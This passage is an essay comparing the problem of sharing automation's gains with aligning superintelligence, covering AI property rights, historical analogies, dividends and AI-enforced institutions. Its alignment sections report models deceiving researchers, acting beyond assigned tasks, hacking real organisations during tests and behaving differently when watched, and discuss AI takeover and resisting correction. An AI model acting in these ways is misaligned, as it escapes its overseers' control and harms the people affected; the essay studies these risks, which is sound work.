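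If the AI system were short of energy instead, the reasoning would reverse, because people need energy to live and the AI could use it more productively. Salib and Goldstein concede that AI rights would not protect humans in that case. They also concede that trading resources helps only for a while, because once AI systems have bought the land and equipment they want, human owners have nothing left to sell them. Their argument is therefore weakest for a society of people who live only from their investments, which is the case Assadi's argument is meant to cover.

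In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), Hanson makes an earlier version of the argument by comparing living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares more that the locals obey the law and leave her savings alone than that they share her values. Hanson argues that if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their own property.

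The comparison leaves out the retiree's ability to move. She can leave with some of her money if the courts in her new country turn against foreigners, but humans could not leave a world run by AI. If engineers knew how to build robots that reliably obeyed the law, they could probably also build ones that cared about people, so relying on law instead of values may not save much effort.

### Losing an economy without a theft

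Humans could lose most of their economic position even if every AI system obeyed the law. New industries would grow fastest, and many of them would belong to companies that AI systems had founded and funded from their own earnings. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so it would miss companies that never joined the list. Human shareholders might have the legal right to dismiss an AI manager but be unable to tell whether it was doing a bad job or whether a replacement would do better.

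The arithmetic of Ruth and Omar also applies to AI systems that own capital. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital, everyone earns 20% a year, AI systems reinvest everything, and humans spend half their returns. The AI systems own more than humans do after about 53 years. By then humans are about 150 times richer than at the start, and no one has taken their property. But they own a minority of the capital in an economy that others run, and land and energy may cost far more than before. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property whatever humans decide about AI rights.

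*On Owning Galaxies*, a reply to people who expect AI shares to buy them planets, argues that humans would not keep even a minority stake, because property rests on force and a superintelligent AI would have more of it than any government. Many such systems might well respect each other's property, as countries respect each other's borders, but not property owned by humans. Even an AI that kept strictly to the law could persuade people to sign their property away.

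Taxes could have the same effect without any trickery. Suppose a tax of 2% a year applied to all wealth, whether humans or AI systems owned it. The person with $1 million who earns 5% would have nothing left after about 31 years if she kept spending $50,000 a year, while an AI investor that reinvested all its returns would still grow by 3% a year. Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite danger, that human governments might tax AI systems so heavily that their rights became worthless. They think this is unlikely because governments would lose the benefits of trade, as they would if they taxed foreign companies too heavily. Humans who lived only from capital would not have that protection.

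A reply published with *On Owning Galaxies* gives the best reason to expect more continuity. If companies manage to build superintelligence that follows its instructions, those instructions will probably resemble today's instructions to serve users and obey the law. The people in charge of the transition would mostly be rich, would want to keep their wealth, and would have little time to design a new economic system. Money and shares could therefore survive. But this assumes that AI will do what its developers intend, which they cannot yet guarantee.

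### Who enforced the law

Both sides of this debate rely on historical examples, which differ most in who controlled the courts and the police. Assadi points out that Amazon does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, although it is vastly more powerful than he is. But Amazon does not run the court that would hear his case, and it has no soldiers to threaten the judge. The example shows that weak owners can be safe under a strong and independent state, but not what happens to them when the powerful party is also the state.

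Pensioners are safe partly because the workers around them expect to retire too. AI systems would have the same reason to keep people who live on capital safe only if they expected to become obsolete themselves and still cared about their own fate afterwards. Assadi does not want to base the argument on pensioners, because AI systems may not share people's norms about how to treat the old.

Europe's landed aristocrats are a closer match for people living from capital. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned most capital and dominated politics. Within one or two centuries, factory and railway owners had overtaken them almost everywhere. In many countries this happened peacefully, and old families often stayed comfortable for generations. But the aristocrats had helped to run the state that enforced their property rights, and the industrialists wanted the same courts to enforce their contracts.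 Both groups were also human beings of similar ability, and the aristocrats could sell land and buy railway shares once they saw what was happening.

Conquered peoples, who did not control the courts, fared much worse. *On Owning Galaxies* cites the Aztecs, whose gold the Spanish took. Assadi answers that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and that some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. These accounts can both be true, because conquerors left property with a few families who made the country easier to govern. AI systems might find some human politicians or executives useful in the same way, but that would do little for an ordinary person with an index fund.

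The Cherokee lost their land even though they had treaties with the United States. Under President Jefferson's policy, they had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Jackson's administration then broke the treaties and forced the Cherokee west. Assadi considers this irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the later wars cost more. Even if this is correct, it did not prevent the removal. Similarly, if AI systems would gain by respecting human property, that protects humans only if the systems recognize their interest and can restrain those that don't.

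British settlers in Tasmania destroyed most of the Aboriginal population in the early nineteenth century. Assadi accepts this as the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the side that took it, and attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. Giving AI systems property early, while they still need people, is meant to create a shared legal system before a similar gap opens between AI systems and people. The experience of the Cherokee shows that such a system can fail when only one side has the power to enforce it.

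People who plan to live from private shares therefore depend, like those who plan to live from a public fund, on a government that still answers to them after it has stopped needing their work. Private ownership makes it harder for a government to take everyone's income in a single vote, but it would not protect owners from a government, run by humans or by AI, that no longer had to obey its own courts.

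## Comparing the difficulty with aligning superintelligence

If AI systems run a country's courts, tax offices and police, a law that shares the gains of automation works only if those systems follow it. Researchers use "alignment" for the work of making AI behave as people want. Some mean that an AI system reliably does what its developers or users intend, and others mean that it does what is good for people. An AI that helps a dictator keep all of a country's income would be aligned in the first sense, even though everyone else gets nothing.

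Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If a superintelligence did what was good for people, it would presumably not leave most of them poor, so solving alignment in this sense would also solve the problem of sharing the gains. Most technical alignment research aims only to make AI do what its developers or users intend, which leaves open who those users are.

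### Which problem people think is harder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, thinks nobody is close to solving alignment. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), it argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones. MIRI expects human extinction if companies build one with anything like today's methods, which would leave nobody to receive a share of automation's gains.

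The claim that sharing would be easy once alignment was solved needs a further argument. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) offers the best one, suggesting that groups with different values could agree on a compromise, design AI systems that embody it, and give those systems the power to enforce it. Alignment would then solve the commitment problem. But the groups would still have to agree, which Finnveden and colleagues consider a much larger obstacle than the cost.

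Other people expect humans to keep control of AI and worry more about which humans will control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two such schools of thought. One expects the first country or company with superintelligence to be able to overpower all the others. The other expects AI to take over much of people's work without ending civilisation, and fears extreme concentrations of wealth. Carvalho's prediction that elites would not support a basic income for workers they no longer needed also assumes that AI keeps working for the elites.

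The main reason to think sharing the gains is harder than alignment is that it requires continuous work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes transition risks, which pass once a change is over, from state risks, which last as long as a situation does. Misalignment is mostly a transition risk, because the danger falls sharply once engineers know how to build AI that does what they intend. The risk that owners will abuse the power such AI gives them is a state risk, and even a small yearly chance of abuse adds up over a century. This contrast is slightly overstated, since engineers may have to align each new generation of AI.

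Kulveit and colleagues' argument about lost leverage suggests that the problem of sharing automation's gains cannot be separated from that of aligning superintelligence. Once people have nothing to withhold, their safety depends on whether those in power, be they human owners or AI systems, care about them.

### The state of alignment in late 2026

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It thought the models probably could not do much harm in secret and were "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. If they did, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

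In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Safety that depends on limited capabilities is unstable, because AI companies are working hard to make their models more capable.

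In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The cancellation is partly good news, since the company found the problem before customers did and gave up a launch. But it also shows that one of the world's best-funded laboratories could not reliably produce the behaviour it wanted.

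Tests can cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Experts disagree about how much more work alignment needs. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's approach looks promising if alignment mainly requires competent management and a company that cares about safety. If the problem is much deeper than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

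### Comparing the two problems point by point

Engineers can run the same test on an AI model thousands of times, which nobody can do with a country. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model that does well may only have learned to pass the tests. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models increasingly know when people are watching them, so future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human control.

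Sharing schemes are hard to test for a similar reason. Every government that pays a dividend today needs its citizens, so how it treats them now is weak evidence of how it would treat them once it no longer needed them. Designers can still run a pilot and calculate what would happen to the dividend if share prices halved.

Failures to share wealth have so far been much easier to reverse than a failure to align superintelligence would be. Alaska's legislature could pay a full dividend next year if enough members voted for it. Nobody could reverse the extinction that Bensinger and colleagues expect. This difference shrinks as automation advances. If a small group owned all the AI and controlled an automated police force, other people might never get another chance to claim a share.

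The two problems also face different opposition. Hardly anyone wants an AI that disobeys its own developers, so AI companies have a selfish reason to work on alignment. But competition makes this harder, because a company that spends six more months on safety may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A misaligned AI could also resist correction, and it might be more capable than the engineers.

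Sharing the gains of automation faces opposition from people who understand it well and would be richer without it. They may need only one repeal to end it. Some owners give up part of their wealth voluntarily. Anthropic recently made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, which Mowshowitz counts among the company's costly steps. But such a gift does not commit future owners to share.

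Time may be very short for alignment. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such AI could speed up progress and leave less time for safety work.

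The public can't easily judge how much time is left to align superintelligence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Voters who want to pass a sharing law before they lose their leverage need the same information, because their deadline depends on the same technology. They also have to defend the law indefinitely after passing it.

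There is much more past experience with sharing wealth than with aligning AI. Norway has followed its spending rule for 25 years and US Social Security has lasted for 90, though both countries still depend on workers. Alignment researchers have only a few years of experience with weaker systems, and some of it is alarming. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. People survived these incidents and could learn from them, but the lessons may not carry over to superintelligence. Anthropic warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it grows.

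Alignment therefore looks harder to solve than sharing the gains of automation, because researchers have no agreed method for aligning a superintelligence, while lawyers already know how to write a constitutional dividend or a ban on selling shares. But sharing looks harder to maintain once achieved, since a dividend can still end after working perfectly for thirty years.

### Four outcomes

| | Gains reach most people | Gains stay with a few |
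|---|---|---|
| **AI does what its users intend** | AI systems carry out laws that pay everyone | AI systems serve a small group, and everyone else depends on its generosity |
| **AI pursues other goals** | People receive income for as long as this suits the AI systems | People lose both their income and any means of getting it back, and may die |

People might receive income from misaligned AI if, as Assadi hopes, AI systems respected human property for their own reasons. People could live comfortably on that income, but no human institution could make it last. If AI obeys a small group, everyone else may be no richer than under misaligned AI, but the group's members are human and may have relatives among the rest of the population or want its admiration. People might also persuade or outlive a ruler, though AI could help him stay in power and choose a like-minded successor.

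Suppose the chance that AI does what its users intend is *a*, and the chance that most people then share the gains is *s*. The chance of both is *a* × *s*, which is 10% if *a* is 50% and *s* is 20%. Raising *a* to 60% would increase it to 12%, while raising *s* to 30% would increase it to 15%. In this example, a percentage point added to *s* is worth more than one added to *a*, even though both alignment and sharing are necessary. The calculation leaves out how bad each failure would be. If misalignment means extinction, raising *a* is also valuable because it keeps people alive, regardless of who gets the gains.

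A dividend shows how closely the two problems depend on each other. Suppose a country taxes AI companies and pays each resident $10,000 a year. One AI system calculates the tax, another decides the companies' appeals, automated police enforce the rulings, and a fourth system sends out the money. If the appeals system secretly favours the companies, the fund can run out of money even though parliament has changed nothing.

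Suppose all four systems work as intended, and the president orders the payment system to skip a region that voted against him. Human clerks might refuse, delay or tell a journalist, but a system that does whatever the president intends would stop the payments at once. Residents could sue, but they would need a court that the president could not instruct in the same way.

Engineers could instead design the payment system to put the law above the president. It would then refuse the order but be harder to correct if it misread the law. An AI system that can overrule its operators is dangerous when nobody can reliably test its alignment. A safer design would let the system refuse an unlawful order and keep making the usual payments, but not act against the president. That would stop a president from suddenly cutting people off from payments, though a determined one could still replace the system.

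A more radical proposal would restore something like the power to strike to people who have no work to withhold. Every robot and data centre would need regular digital authorisation to keep running, and each person would control an equal share of it. If fewer than, say, 75% of people gave their consent, production would stop. But a government could punish anyone who withdrew consent, and owners could try to remove these digital locks, probably with the help of their own AI systems. The locks would hold only if those systems refused to help, so this proposal also depends on alignment.

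### AI as the enforcer of a promise

Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could maintain an institution for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't predict that anyone will use it this way. Their method would have four parts if applied to a dividend.

The founders would first record what they meant in far more detail than a written law can hold. When Alaska's judges interpreted the 1976 amendment, they had little evidence of what its drafters meant. An AI system that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the drafters could be used to predict how they would probably have answered.

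The institution would then store many copies of this system in different places and decide each case by majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of misjudging a case, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Voting does not help if all the copies share a flaw, as they might if they came from the same faulty training.

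AI systems also learn as they work, which could gradually change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to a version it had tested, and have fresh copies check the decisions of experienced ones. For a difficult case, it could start several copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agreed. Finnveden and colleagues note that resetting and testing AI systems in this way could be a serious wrong if the systems have morally important experiences.

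Finally, the institution would need enough economic and military power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine most of the world's major powers agreeing to set it up. The institution would watch people closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

They think the alignment needed for this is easier than aligning a superintelligence, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and the institution could use slow and expensive safety methods, since it could ban competitors. But they are less sure about alignment than about storage or defence, and warn that if misaligned AI spreads first, there may be no time to solve the problem.

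No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this weak evidence that none could. Governments have fallen to foreign armies, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. A world institution would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems need not age or join a coup. However, *Weak point in "most important century"* defends a series of articles that relies on such lasting stability, but concedes that the series' treatment of it is "pretty hand-wavy".

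The bigger difficulty for sharing is that the same methods would work equally well for a dictator. An automated army that never joins a coup protects whatever arrangement it serves. An AI trustee that ran one country's fund and had no army would be less frightening, but a legislature could dismiss it as easily as a human trustee. The more reliably AI can enforce a dividend against a future government, the less that government can do to correct a mistake by the AI or its founders.

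### Preserving mistakes

If perfectly loyal AI systems had enforced the first versions of Alaska's schemes, newcomers would still receive smaller dividends, and Congress could not have let the Native corporations issue shares to younger people. People born later would live under rules they had no part in making and could not change.

An enforcer could also follow the founders' words long after they had stopped making sense. Inflation might make a dividend fixed at $10,000 worthless, or a rule written for residents of one country might exclude people who moved to a new settlement in space. Asking a stored AI what the founders would have wanted helps with cases like these, but not if the founders wanted something unfair.

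Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution can be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The founders could also protect an arrangement for a few decades, see how it worked, and extend the protection later. A dividend might be guaranteed for thirty years, after which voters would decide whether to renew it. Payments would continue until they agreed on a replacement.

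They also argue that refusing to make anything permanent may not keep the future open. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of falling into an arrangement that nobody could undo, the chance of doing so within a thousand years would be 63%. Protecting a few basic rights early could prevent a much worse arrangement from becoming permanent. This is a reasonable case for protecting voting rights and a minimum income, but a much weaker one for making the details of a fund permanent.

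Allowing amendments brings back some of the danger that enforcement was meant to remove, because a majority could vote to end the dividend or exclude a minority. If repeal required a second vote ten years later, and voters confirmed only a quarter of repeals, a yearly repeal risk of 2% would fall to 0.5%. Real mistakes would also take longer to correct, so voters might need a quicker process for increasing payments or admitting new people than for reducing payments.

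AI systems could then protect the right to vote instead of a particular payment. They would keep the list of voters, add each person who reached voting age, and refuse to remove anyone without a court hearing. Later generations could replace the dividend with something better, but a government could not first remove the people who would vote against it, as Kuwait's government could.
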